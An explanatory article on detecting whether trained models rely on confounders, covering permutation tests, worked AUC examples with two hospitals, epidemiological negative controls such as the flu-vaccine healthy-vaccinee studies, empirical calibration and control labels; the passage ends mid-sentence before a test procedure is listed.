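# Negative controls and permutation tests for showing that a trained model relies on a confounder

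## What it means for a model to rely on a confounder

Developers train a machine-learning model on inputs, such as chest X-rays, each paired with the right answer (the label), and then score it on examples they kept out of training. A high score shows that the model's answers agree with the labels, but not which part of the input produced the agreement. That part may be something that merely accompanies the right answer. For example, hospitals differ in how often their patients have pneumonia and in how their X-rays look, including the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the picture. A model can therefore score well at detecting pneumonia by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from.

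The hospital is then a confounder, a variable associated with both the model's input and the label, through which a model can predict the label without the intended signal. Researchers look for the influence of confounders with two old statistical ideas. A negative control, which epidemiologists use to check their own studies, is a comparison in which the effect of interest cannot be present, so a positive finding points to bias. A permutation test compares a result with the results of the same calculation on shuffled data. For both, researchers need to specify what they want to detect, because "the model uses the hospital" can mean several things.

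### The paths from confounder to prediction

Write X for the input, Y for the true label (1 for disease, 0 for none), Ŷ for the model's output and C for the confounder. The model computes Ŷ from X and nothing else. Nobody types in the name of the hospital, so C can affect Ŷ only by way of X. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, drew the possible routes for a phone-based test of Parkinson's disease, where C was the participant's age. For hospitals they look like this:

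- C → X → Ŷ. The hospital leaves a trace in the picture, and the output responds to the trace.
- C ↔ Y → X → Ŷ. The hospital goes with the disease, the disease shows in the lungs, and the output responds to the lungs.

Developers want the model to use the route through the lungs, but that route also links Ŷ to C. The arrow between C and Y is double-headed because the two can be correlated for more than one reason. Age is a real risk factor for Parkinson's, but enrolment alone can also create an association between age and the disease in the sample, because younger people and people with the disease sign up for phone studies more readily. A model can learn either kind of correlation, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) calls world-induced and sampling-induced, respectively.

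### Available, associated, relied on

A confounder is available if it can be inferred from the input and predicts the label, whether or not a given model uses it. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) measure these two properties separately, as "detectability" (how well C can be inferred from X) and "utility" (how much information C gives about Y). In a set of 25,331 skin-lesion images, the year of collection and the original height and width of the image ranked highest on the two measures together, well ahead of the patient's age or sex. The original height and width stayed detectable even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same resolution. They rightly present such findings as hypotheses about what a model might exploit.

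An association between a model's outputs Ŷ and a confounder C does not prove that the model relies on C, as Spisak (2022) explains in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*. Suppose 40% of patients at one hospital have the disease and 10% at another. A model that predicts the disease perfectly, without using any information about the hospital, will flag 40% of patients at the first and 10% at the second because the disease rates differ.

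A model relies on a confounder if its output would change when the confounder's trace in the input was changed and everything else was kept the same. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure this almost directly. They take the model's score for its predicted class on an image and subtract its score for the same class on a matched copy without the cue, such as a water background behind a bird. The model can count as relying on the cue even if its predicted class doesn't change.

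It is hard to change a confounder while keeping everything else fixed. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) study detectors of fake speech, where the ideal test would alter an accidental artefact of the recording without affecting the traces left by the speech synthesiser. They argue that changes to the silent stretches come close to this. A drop in performance after they filter out a frequency band is ambiguous, because the filter may also have hidden the synthesiser's traces.

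In practice, an attribute can be available to a model without the model relying on it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, first trained networks to read patient attributes from the images. The AUC was 0.96 for sex and 0.97 for the presence of a pacemaker. AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. They then trained networks to diagnose heart failure on data in which one attribute coincided perfectly with the diagnosis, and tested them on 111 patients among whom it did not. With sex as the attribute, the AUC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on unskewed data. With pacemakers, the AUC did not drop, although pacemakers were about as easy to read as sex. This is weak evidence that the network ignored pacemakers, because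 only 9% of patients had one and the error bars were wide.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution by using a confounder and fails when the association changes. Whether reliance on a confounder is a shortcut therefore depends partly on where the model is used. Jabbour and colleagues note that a correlation that holds everywhere, such as that between old age and pneumonia, may help the model. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) works through a small mathematical case in which a shortcut correlation in training, a learned rule that uses it, and failure at test time do not always occur together. Some definitions are much wider. Under the one in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), any imperfect model of a task that has a true "core" feature must also have a shortcut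 feature, so a test for shortcuts would reveal little.

### Confounded predictions and confounded effects

Epidemiologists built their tests for a different problem. They want to know how changing an exposure would affect an outcome, such as whether drinking less coffee would reduce heart disease. If smokers drink more coffee and also have more heart disease, smoking confounds the comparison between people who drink more coffee and people who drink less. The resulting estimate is biased, and adding more people to the study doesn't remove the bias.

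A confounded prediction can still be correct. In the population just described, coffee drinking does predict heart disease, so a model that uses it will score well there. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) describes two ways that relying on a confounder can cause harm. A researcher may wrongly conclude that the model has captured the disease process, or the model's performance may fall when it is used somewhere the confounder has a different distribution.

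*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) uses "confounder" in the strict sense, for a variable that causally influences both the predictor and the outcome. Steinmann and colleagues show how machine-learning usage can differ, with the example of a model that should tell waterbirds from landbirds but relies on the background instead. Machine-learning papers often call the background the confounder, but in the causal diagram the common cause of the background and the label is the bird's own anatomy and abilities, which the model should use. Steinmann and colleagues would keep "confounder" for the causal sense. Most work on testing predictions uses the broader sense, which is adequate as long as nobody takes it to imply a causal estimate.

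An auditor with access to the model can rerun it on an altered input, whereas an epidemiologist cannot rerun a patient's life without the coffee. When the input cannot be altered cleanly, the auditor has only the observed values of Y, Ŷ and C, and can use the tests borrowed from epidemiology. In these tests, the intended signal in X takes the place of an exposure such as coffee.

### Two hospitals

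Hospital A and Hospital B have 1,000 patients each. The disease affects 400 patients at A and 100 at B. A model we call the hospital reader responds only to which hospital an image came from. It gives every patient at A one score and every patient at B a lower one.

Its AUC is calculated by comparing each of the 500 diseased patients with each of the 1,500 healthy ones, which makes 750,000 pairs. The formula in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (Gneiting and Walz, 2019) gives a pair one point if the diseased patient scores higher, half a point if the two tie and zero otherwise, then averages the points over all pairs.

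| Diseased patient at | Healthy patient at | Pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 400 × 900 = 360,000 | right order |
| A | A | 400 × 600 = 240,000 | tie |
| B | B | 100 × 900 = 90,000 | tie |
| B | A | 100 × 600 = 60,000 | wrong order |

The 330,000 pairs within a hospital are all ties, so they contribute 165,000 points. The overall AUC is (360,000 + 165,000) / 750,000 = 0.70, but the AUC within either hospital is 0.50.

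An AUC of 0.70 would look normal in a published table, and a real example is more extreme. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. Sorting patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites.

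### Testing by shuffling

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually the claim that some effect or association is absent. The tester chooses a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the claim is false, such as the AUC. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. By convention, testers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most 0.05, a cut-off they should fix in advance. A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and a valid test with this cut-off produces one at most 5% of the time. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists.

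*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) covers 25 common misreadings of these terms. Two matter a good deal for audits. A small p-value does not show which assumption failed. It may be the null hypothesis or something in how the researchers collected or selected the data. A large p-value also does not show that the null is true, since a small study can easily miss a large effect. The pacemaker result above is an example.

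The permutation test goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1935. To apply it to a model, an analyst computes the AUC, shuffles the labels among the patients while leaving the predictions in place, and computes the AUC again. If b of m shuffles give an AUC at least as large as the original, the p-value is (b + 1) / (m + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that leaving out the added ones produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, their formula puts the false-positive rate at 9.5% when the ones are omitted. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, supplied the formal conditions and proofs.

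The test is valid if the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the predictions carry no information about the labels, and the patients are independent draws from one population, every assignment of labels to patients was as likely as the one that occurred. Exchangeability fails if, for example, each patient contributes four X-rays with the same label and the tester shuffles the labels across individual images.

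For the hospital reader, the shuffled AUCs centre on 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.013. The observed AUC of 0.70 is about 15 standard deviations higher, so 999 shuffles would almost certainly give the smallest possible p-value, 0.001. (With this many patients, even an AUC of 0.53 would usually be significant, so effect sizes should be reported alongside p-values.) The test is right to reject the null hypothesis of no association, because the hospital reader's predictions do carry information about the disease. But it would also reject that hypothesis for a model that examines the lungs. An auditor needs a null hypothesis that allows for association through the hospital. One way to test this is a restricted permutation, which shuffles labels only among patients of the same hospital.

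### Why held-out data do not expose the hospital reader

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to set aside a random part of the data and score the model on that. A random fifth of the 2,000 patients contains, on average, 80 diseased and 120 healthy patients from A, and 20 diseased and 180 healthy patients from B. The number of pairs falls to 30,000, but the proportions stay the same, so the AUC is again 0.70.

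Testing on random held-out data can detect overfitting, in which a model has memorised quirks of individual training examples. The link between hospital and disease runs through the whole pool, so a random split leaves it in both the training and test data. The hospital reader fails only on data where that link is different. Its AUC would be 0.50 if both hospitals had a disease rate of 25%, and 0.30 if A and B swapped rates.

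Zech and colleagues ran nearly this experiment. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% had pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network's AUC was 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, which were not used in training. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other hospital, the held-out AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. I think this is the clearest evidence that a good score on a random split is no evidence against reliance on a confounder.

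### What an auditor can ask

We can tell from the data alone, before training a model, whether a confounder is available. To tell whether a model uses it, we need the model or at least its predictions. High availability doesn't show that the model uses the confounder, but it makes checking more urgent.

For the hospital reader, all of the score above chance, 0.20 of AUC, depends on the confounder. For a model that reads several things at once, subtracting the confounder's own score from the model's is a misleading way to measure this dependence. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on the pooled data reached 0.931, only 0.07 above what the hospital gives by itself. Yet it scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the other hospital, where knowing the hospital could not help, which suggests that it saw more in the lungs than the 0.07 difference implies.

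Something else clearly contributed to that network's predictions, but the figures don't show whether it was pneumonia or another confounder within each hospital, such as the portable scanners used for the sickest patients.

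## Negative controls in epidemiology

Researchers who have recorded a confounder can compare patients who match on it, for example patients from the same hospital. Epidemiologists, however, often suspect a confounder that nobody recorded. Medical records list diagnoses and prescriptions but seldom show how frail a patient looked when a doctor decided against a treatment. A negative control can reveal the influence of such a confounder even if nobody measured it.

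Negative controls come from laboratory experiments. A biologist who tests whether a drug kills bacteria also prepares a dish with everything except the drug. If the bacteria die there too, something other than the drug killed them. Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen popularized the term in epidemiology with a 2010 paper. Epidemiologists cannot remove an exposure from a patient's past (though an auditor can sometimes remove a feature from an image), so they repeat their analysis with a different outcome or exposure for which they already believe the true effect is zero.

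### Two conditions on a valid control

Take the coffee study again, and suppose that nobody recorded who smokes. Call coffee drinking the exposure A, heart disease the outcome Y, and smoking the unmeasured confounder U. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate the two conditions that Lipsitch and colleagues set:

1. The control has no causal link to the variable of interest. The exposure must not cause a negative-control outcome, directly or indirectly, and a negative-control exposure must not cause the outcome.
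2. The control shares the bias structure of the variable it replaces. Whatever could create a false association between A and Y must also be able to create one in the control analysis.

With N for the control, the causal diagrams look like this:

- The study of interest has U → A and U → Y, and also A → Y if coffee has an effect of its own.
- With a negative-control outcome, the diagram has U → A and U → N, and no arrow from A to N. Lung cancer would do, if coffee does not cause it.
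- With a negative-control exposure, the diagram has U → N and U → Y, and no arrow from N to Y. Carrying a cigarette lighter would do.

Coffee does not cause lung cancer, so if coffee drinkers have more of it, the likely explanation is something like smoking. Smoking could also distort the result for coffee and heart disease.

*Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* (Trang, Bazelier and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from drug safety. Researchers studying COVID-19 vaccines and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, used swimmer's ear as a control outcome. There is no evidence that the vaccines cause swimmer's ear, and the researchers expected lockdowns and infections to affect it much as they affect myocarditis. In a study of whether fluoroquinolone antibiotics cause seizures, macrolides, another class of antibiotics, are a suitable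 control exposure. Doctors prescribe both for respiratory infections, which can raise the risk of a seizure, but macrolides have no known effect on seizures.

Researchers can gather evidence for the first condition from drug labels, trials and case reports. They cannot verify the second, because it concerns unmeasured variables. They can argue for it, but few do. Bots and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which only 4.3% (about eight papers) explained why the control should share the bias of the variable of interest, and 43.5% did not specify which type of bias they were trying to address. As a partial check, researchers can test whether the control and the variable of interest share the measured confounders, as in the dissertation *Strengthening Negative Control Analyses in Observational Studies* (2025).

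Whether a control shares the bias also depends on the study design. Trang and colleagues describe a vaccine safety study that compared periods soon after vaccination with other periods in the same person's life. Hip fractures were a sensible control outcome because people's use of hospitals changed during the pandemic. In a study comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people on the same dates, both groups would be at the same stage of the pandemic, so hip fractures couldn't be used to detect this bias.

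A control exposure can also suggest confounding where there is none. Suppose coffee caused heart disease and smoking did not. People who carry lighters would still have more heart disease, because they are more likely to smoke and smokers drink more coffee (the path N ← U → A → Y). Comparing only people who drink the same amount of coffee blocks this path. But nobody knows in advance whether U affects Y, so Trang and colleagues suggest running the analysis with and without adjustment for the exposure A, and treating agreement between the two as reassuring.

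### Vaccinated people who survived before the flu arrived

Many observational studies found that older people who had a flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the flu season than those who did not. The vaccine may have prevented deaths, but healthier people may also be more likely to get vaccinated. To separate the two explanations, *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years and made the same comparison before, during and after each flu season. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people, with 95% confidence intervals.

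| Period | Death from any cause | Hospitalization for pneumonia or influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During it | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After it | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Here the negative-control outcome is the original outcome, death, measured before the flu season instead of during it. A flu vaccine should prevent almost no deaths when almost no flu is circulating, so the first condition is met. The second is plausible because general health affects both whether people get vaccinated and their chance of dying in any month. Vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death before the season, a larger difference than during it. The researchers concluded that relatively healthy seniors were more likely to get the vaccine, and that this bias was large enough to explain the whole association during the flu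 season.

Adjusting for recorded illnesses, the usual remedy, made the bias worse, moving the estimates further from 1 in all three periods. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* reports the same pattern among about 140,000 seniors in Manitoba. The vaccine appeared more effective before the season than during it, and adjustment raised the estimates of effectiveness. Two biases were probably acting in opposite directions. The 2007 study *Effectiveness of influenza vaccine in the community-dwelling elderly* found that most recorded high-risk conditions were more common among vaccinated people in another large cohort. Vaccinated people therefore look sicker in the records, although they are healthier in ways that the records miss. Adjusting for the recorded conditions removes only the first bias, which was partly hiding the second.

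Dividing the death ratio during the season by the control ratio from before it would correct the estimate only if the bias stayed constant, but the control ratio rose from 0.39 to 0.74 over the winter. The division gives 0.56 / 0.39 = 1.44, which would wrongly imply that the vaccine raised the death rate by 44%. If the bias during the season was instead halfway between its earlier and later values (on a logarithmic scale), bias alone would produce ratios of 0.54 for deaths and 0.83 for hospitalizations, close to the observed 0.56 and 0.82. This interpolation is crude, but it is consistent with the researchers' conclusion that bias could account for the entire observed association.

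That conclusion is compatible with a modest benefit. Baxter, Ray and Fireman (2010), in *Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations*, also found an association before the season, and estimated the vaccine's effect from how the association strengthened once influenza arrived. They estimated that vaccination prevented 8.5% of hospitalizations for pneumonia and influenza among people aged 65 and over (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 13.5%), and 12.4% among those aged 50 to 64. A failed negative control shows that the original comparison is biased, but the effect may still be real.

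The systematic review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* describes a dispute over whether the months outside the season are a valid control. Hak and colleagues suggested that some influenza circulates before and after the official season, and that an infection can raise the risk of death for months afterwards. Either would break the first condition. However, if infections before the season explained the apparent benefit then, it should have been smaller than the benefit during the season, but it was larger. Nichol and colleagues objected to the proposed source of the bias because many frail people do get vaccinated. Wong and colleagues found support for the control when they reanalysed a database with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects who gets vaccinated but should not otherwise affect the risk of death. The association outside the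 season disappeared, as it should if differences in health had caused it.

### When the control shows nothing

In the 2007 study, which covered 713,872 person-seasons, vaccination was associated with a 48% lower risk of death and a 27% lower risk of hospitalization for pneumonia or influenza. As a negative control, the team also compared summer hospitalizations and found no difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, according to Science News' *Fueling a Flu Debate*.

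This is much less reassuring than it seems, because the more striking claim was about deaths in winter. In the cohort of 72,527 seniors, the difference in hospitalizations had nearly vanished after the flu season, but the risk of death was still 26% lower among the vaccinated. A clean result for summer hospitalizations is therefore compatible with a large bias in winter deaths. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out more generally in *Negative controls* that a small bias in the control analysis can accompany a substantial one in the main analysis, so even a very precise null result for the control would not rule out the latter.

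Most null results are imprecise. Suppose a study finds a relative risk of 1.4, and the negative control gives a relative risk of 1.1 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.5. The control result is not statistically significant, but its interval includes 1.4, so a bias large enough to produce the entire finding would fit the data. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as a null result and to consider whether the control analysis has enough power. Low power is a particular problem when the control outcome is rare.

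Opposing biases can also cancel in the control analysis. In the vaccine studies, if the recorded illnesses and the unrecorded frailty had balanced before the season, the control would have shown no association even though both biases were present. Some errors, such as recording the wrong people as exposed, tend to hide real associations instead of creating false ones. Negative controls are poor at detecting these errors because they have no true association to hide, and Bots and colleagues recommend positive controls for them.

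### Calibration with many controls

A single negative control gives only one estimate of the bias, but with dozens of them researchers can estimate how much the bias varies and account for that variation in the test. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues developed a way to do this for drug safety in *Interpreting observational studies* (2014).

The researchers first imitated three published analyses, using different databases. The first was a cohort study of isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, and acute liver injury. The second was a case–control study of the antidepressant sertraline and bleeding in the upper digestive tract, which compared people who had a bleed with similar people who did not. The third examined the same drug and outcome in a self-controlled case series, which compares periods on and off the drug within the same person. The researchers then reran each analysis on drugs that should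 not cause the outcome. They included a drug only if its official label did not list the outcome, a standard reference book did not list the drug as a cause, and a manual search found no study showing that it was one. This left 37 drugs for liver injury and 67 for bleeding, of which 34 and 46, respectively, had enough data for an estimate.

If the ordinary p-values were right, about 5% of these harmless drugs would have had significant results. Instead, 50% did in the cohort design and 72% did in each of the other two designs.

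The calibration treats this excess as information. It works with the logarithm of the relative risk (or odds ratio), so that no effect is 0. Each control drug has its own bias, defined as the estimate that the study would return for it if the study were infinitely large. An ordinary test assumes that this bias is 0. Schuemie and colleagues assume instead that the biases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. The observed estimate for each drug scatters around its bias by an amount that its standard error, SE, describes. They choose the μ and σ that make the full set of control estimates most probable. For a new drug, the calibrated test statistic is

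z = (estimate − μ) / √(σ² + SE²).

For example, suppose the controls give μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.15, and a new drug has an estimate of 0.5 (a relative risk of about 1.65) with a standard error of 0.1. The ordinary z is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, with a p-value below one in a million. Subtracting the average bias leaves 0.3, and the denominator grows from 0.1 to √(0.0225 + 0.01), or about 0.18, so the calibrated z is about 1.7 and the p-value about 0.10. A bigger study would not help much, because more patients do not reduce uncertainty about the bias in this particular comparison. Even with a standard error of zero, z would only reach 0.3 / 0.15 = 2.

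The three designs gave very different bias distributions. The researchers calibrated each control drug using only the others, then counted how many controls were significant.

| Design and drug | Significant controls before | Significant controls after | μ | σ | Calibrated p for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort, isoniazid | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Case–control, sertraline | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
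| Self-controlled, sertraline | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

All three analyses had p-values below 0.001 before calibration. In the case–control design, μ = 0.90 means that a typical harmless drug appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by about 2.5. Sertraline's odds ratio was 2.2, so it looked slightly safer than a typical drug with no effect. The cohort design had almost no bias on average, yet half of its controls were significant, some apparently protective and others apparently harmful. Averaging those controls would have made the design look sound, a problem Bots and colleagues warn about when researchers pool several controls into one estimate.

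Schuemie and colleagues also applied the method to 4,970 articles whose abstracts gave an effect estimate. On the usual assumption of no bias, 82% of the estimates were significant. This fell to 38% with μ = 0 and σ = 0.25, which they considered modest. They infer that at least 54% of the significant findings would lose significance after calibration. This figure depends on whether the bias in three analyses is representative of the bias in thousands of others, and they say that researchers must repeat the calibration for every database.

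Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably misses far more real effects. A calibrated p-value of 0.71 does not rule out that sertraline causes bleeds, because a study with this much bias could hardly have detected the effect even if it existed.

The second condition on a valid control still applies to calibration, but more loosely. The controls as a set must represent the biases that could affect the estimate for the drug of interest, though no single control has to share that drug's exact confounders. Schuemie and colleagues give the example of a study of diet, in which other foods are probably good controls but the last digit of a person's zip code is not. The digit has no effect on health, but nothing biases its association with health either, so a set of such controls would make any study look unbiased.

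Bots and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen for the conclusion that calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones when the controls do not represent the relevant biases. In a commentary, Schuemie (2016) pointed to the leave-one-out results as strong support for the method. Those results show that one harmless drug behaves much like the others, but they cannot show that sertraline does, since doctors may prescribe it to patients who differ from those taking the control drugs. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) replaces the single normal distribution with a mixture to handle sets in which only some of the controls are valid. This version detected real effects more often in simulations, but Schuemie and colleagues had tried mixtures on the 2014 drug data and seen no improvement.

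How much calibration changes a result depends on the study. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, a large cohort study, 10 of 22 control outcomes were significant before calibration and none were afterwards. None of the eight skin diseases stayed significant. The bias was typically only about 6% in either direction, but very large samples can make even a bias that small statistically significant. In *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis*, between 91% and 96% of the confidence intervals for the control outcomes included the null value, close to the ideal 95%, and calibration changed little. Both drugs treat the same condition, which probably made the two groups of women more alike from the start.

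Researchers can also calibrate confidence intervals, but to do so they need to know how the bias behaves when the true effect is not zero, which negative controls cannot show. OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals*, the documentation for a widely shared software package, says that users can assume the bias is the same at every effect size. The alternative is to create controls with a known effect, for example by adding simulated cases until a control outcome is twice as common among exposed people.

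### Correcting an estimate with a pair of controls

With one control exposure and one control outcome, researchers can sometimes estimate the bias from an unmeasured confounder and subtract it. They first compare people who have the same exposure but differ by one unit on the control exposure. The control exposure affects neither outcome, so any difference in outcomes between these people comes from the confounder. If the main outcome is 0.6 higher and the control outcome 0.2 higher, the confounder moves the main outcome three times as much as the control outcome. Researchers then compare exposed and unexposed people who have the same value of the control exposure. If the control outcome is 0.1 higher among the exposed, all of that difference is bias, and the matching bias in the main outcome is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Subtracting this from an observed difference of 0.5 in the main outcome leaves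 an effect of 0.2. This double-negative-control method requires both controls to satisfy both conditions, and the control exposure must track the confounder closely enough that the 0.2 difference in the control outcome is not mostly noise. The method also requires a stable relation between the two outcomes' responses to the confounder, called a confounding bridge. In this example the bridge is a fixed ratio of three, but statisticians can define it for more complicated relations. The broader theory, proximal causal inference, treats measured covariates as at best imperfect proxies for the real confounders and uses negative controls as such proxies.

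Measurement error can make these corrections unreliable. If a questionnaire records lighters inaccurately, the association between lighters and heart disease will look weaker than it is, and a researcher who uses it to estimate the confounding will subtract too little. Bots and colleagues cite a 2018 simulation study in which corrections based on control exposures were unreliable when either the exposure of interest or the control contained measurement error. Penning de Vries and Groenwold studied a related method that uses a single control outcome, and found that even purely random error in the main outcome biased the corrected estimate. They suggest that researchers should sometimes forgo an exact correction and use weaker assumptions that are easier to check, even if these only narrow down how large the confounding could be.

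## Labels a model should not be able to predict, and inputs with the signal removed

An auditor can make a negative control for a trained model by changing either the label or the input. If the model diagnoses disease from chest X-rays, the auditor can keep the images and replace the diagnosis with something the lungs cannot show, such as whether the patient came to the hospital by bus. The auditor can also keep the diagnosis and remove the lungs from the images. In both cases the intended signal cannot help the model, so performance above chance must come from something else.

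The bus label is a negative-control outcome, or control label for short. The two conditions from epidemiology carry over, with the intended signal in the place of the exposure:

1. The intended content of the input has no bearing on the control label. Healthy and diseased lungs look the same on bus passengers as on everyone else.
2. The control label shares the suspected confounder. Bus travel has to be more common at one hospital than at the other, and the hospital has to leave a trace in the images.

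A label assigned to each patient by coin toss would meet the first condition but not the second. No model could predict it, so a null result would be uninformative.

Suppose that 60% of patients at Hospital A and 20% at Hospital B came by bus, and that within each hospital the sick and the healthy were equally likely to have come by bus. An auditor could calculate three different AUCs for bus travel.

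| Model | AUC for bus travel |
|---|---|
| A new network, trained to predict bus travel | 0.71 |
| The hospital reader, unchanged | 0.71 |
| A perfect disease detector, unchanged | 0.56 |

The new network learns to recognize the hospital because nothing else in the image helps it predict the label. It would reach 0.71 whether or not the existing diagnostic model relied on the hospital, so this result shows only that the hospital can be identified from the images.

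Testing the existing models is more informative, but even the perfect detector predicts bus travel better than chance. Hospital A has more disease and more bus passengers, so 32.5% of the passengers are sick, compared with 20% of the other patients. If a model's scores predict bus travel, the auditor learns that the scores are associated with the hospital, but that association may be due entirely to the disease. This differs from epidemiology, where a researcher who finds more lung cancer among coffee drinkers can suspect bias in the coffee study.

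### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling tried control labels on real images in a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, using ResNet18s, which are small networks by current standards. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they trained the networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether a patient abstained from beer and whether a patient abstained from refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

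The clinic where the X-ray was taken is one likely source of these scores. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, an earlier analysis of the same collection, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinical center from the X-ray with over 95% accuracy. Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed substantially between centers. A network that recognizes the center can therefore predict outcomes from how they vary between centers, and beer drinking from local differences in diet.

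Removing the center's influence did not solve the problem. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an announcement from the researchers' own institution, describes their attempts to remove such biases as only marginally successful. Hill said that when they blocked one cue, the network learned another it had not used before. A network could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. This supports using control labels, which can expose the combined effect of cues that nobody has thought to list.

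It is less clear that beer meets the first condition. The researchers wrote that the models had found no "hidden truth about beans or beer" in the knees. But men drink more beer than women on average and have larger knee bones, so some of the 0.73 may come from ordinary anatomy, which a model for osteoarthritis is supposed to examine. Calculating the AUC separately for men and women would help distinguish this from the influence of scanners and clinics.

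The researchers trained their networks on the nonsense labels, so even a perfect control label would not show what an existing osteoarthritis model does. They acknowledge that a model's ability to learn such variables "merely establishes potential".

### Detectable and useful attributes

The beer network measures something close to what Drenkow and colleagues call detectability, for whatever mixture of cues goes with beer. Availability also depends on utility, or how informative the attribute is about the real label, and their audit, G-AUDIT, measures both. In their skin-lesion images, the patient's skin color had a detectability of 0.42, well above age or sex, but a utility of 0.000, compared with 0.052 for the year of collection. A network could therefore learn to detect skin color in these images without getting any better at predicting whether a lesion was malignant.

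The same measures can be applied to text. Drenkow and colleagues audited 5,201 passages from medical records that annotators had checked for stigmatizing language about patients. For two of the three kinds of stigmatizing language, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Performance could still differ between groups, because all the obstetrics and gynecology patients were female and about 95% of the pediatrics patients were Black. For the third kind, which concerned patients' credibility, sex was more detectable than any attribute in the other text tasks, but none of the attributes had much utility.

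In 34,386 intensive care records, some of the most detectable attributes were whether particular values were missing. A missing temperature, for example, was trivial to detect because the data marked it with a negative number. The researchers also planted an artificial attribute and varied its utility to estimate the most harm a fully detectable shortcut could do. At the utilities they observed in the real data, such a shortcut could lower the AUC by as much as 0.2.

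G-AUDIT can only assess attributes that someone has recorded, whereas a control label such as beer can reveal a confounder that is missing from the metadata. An auditor could first test whether a model can predict control labels from the images and, if it can, use G-AUDIT to rank the recorded attributes that might explain why.

### Comparing permissible and impermissible outcomes

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test that keeps the model fixed. The auditor chooses one or more permissible outcomes, which the model may reasonably predict, and an impermissible one, such as race. A model has discriminant validity, a term from psychological testing, if it predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one. Unlike a true negative control, the impermissible outcome may be correlated with the intended target, so the test requires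 only that the model predict it less well.

The comparison uses a loss, which is a penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened. Let L₁ to L_M be the losses for M permissible outcomes and L̃ the loss for the impermissible one. Coston defines two possibilities:

- Loss discriminance means that the expected value of L̃ is greater than that of every permissible loss.
- Loss indiscriminance means that the expected value of L̃ is less than or equal to that of at least one permissible loss.

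The null hypothesis is indiscriminance. A "falsification procedure" is any procedure that returns the verdict "indiscriminant" with high probability when this hypothesis is true, so a verdict of "discriminant" is evidence in the model's favor. A verdict of "indiscriminant" is inconclusive, because the model may have failed or the sample may have been too small.

The procedure has four steps:

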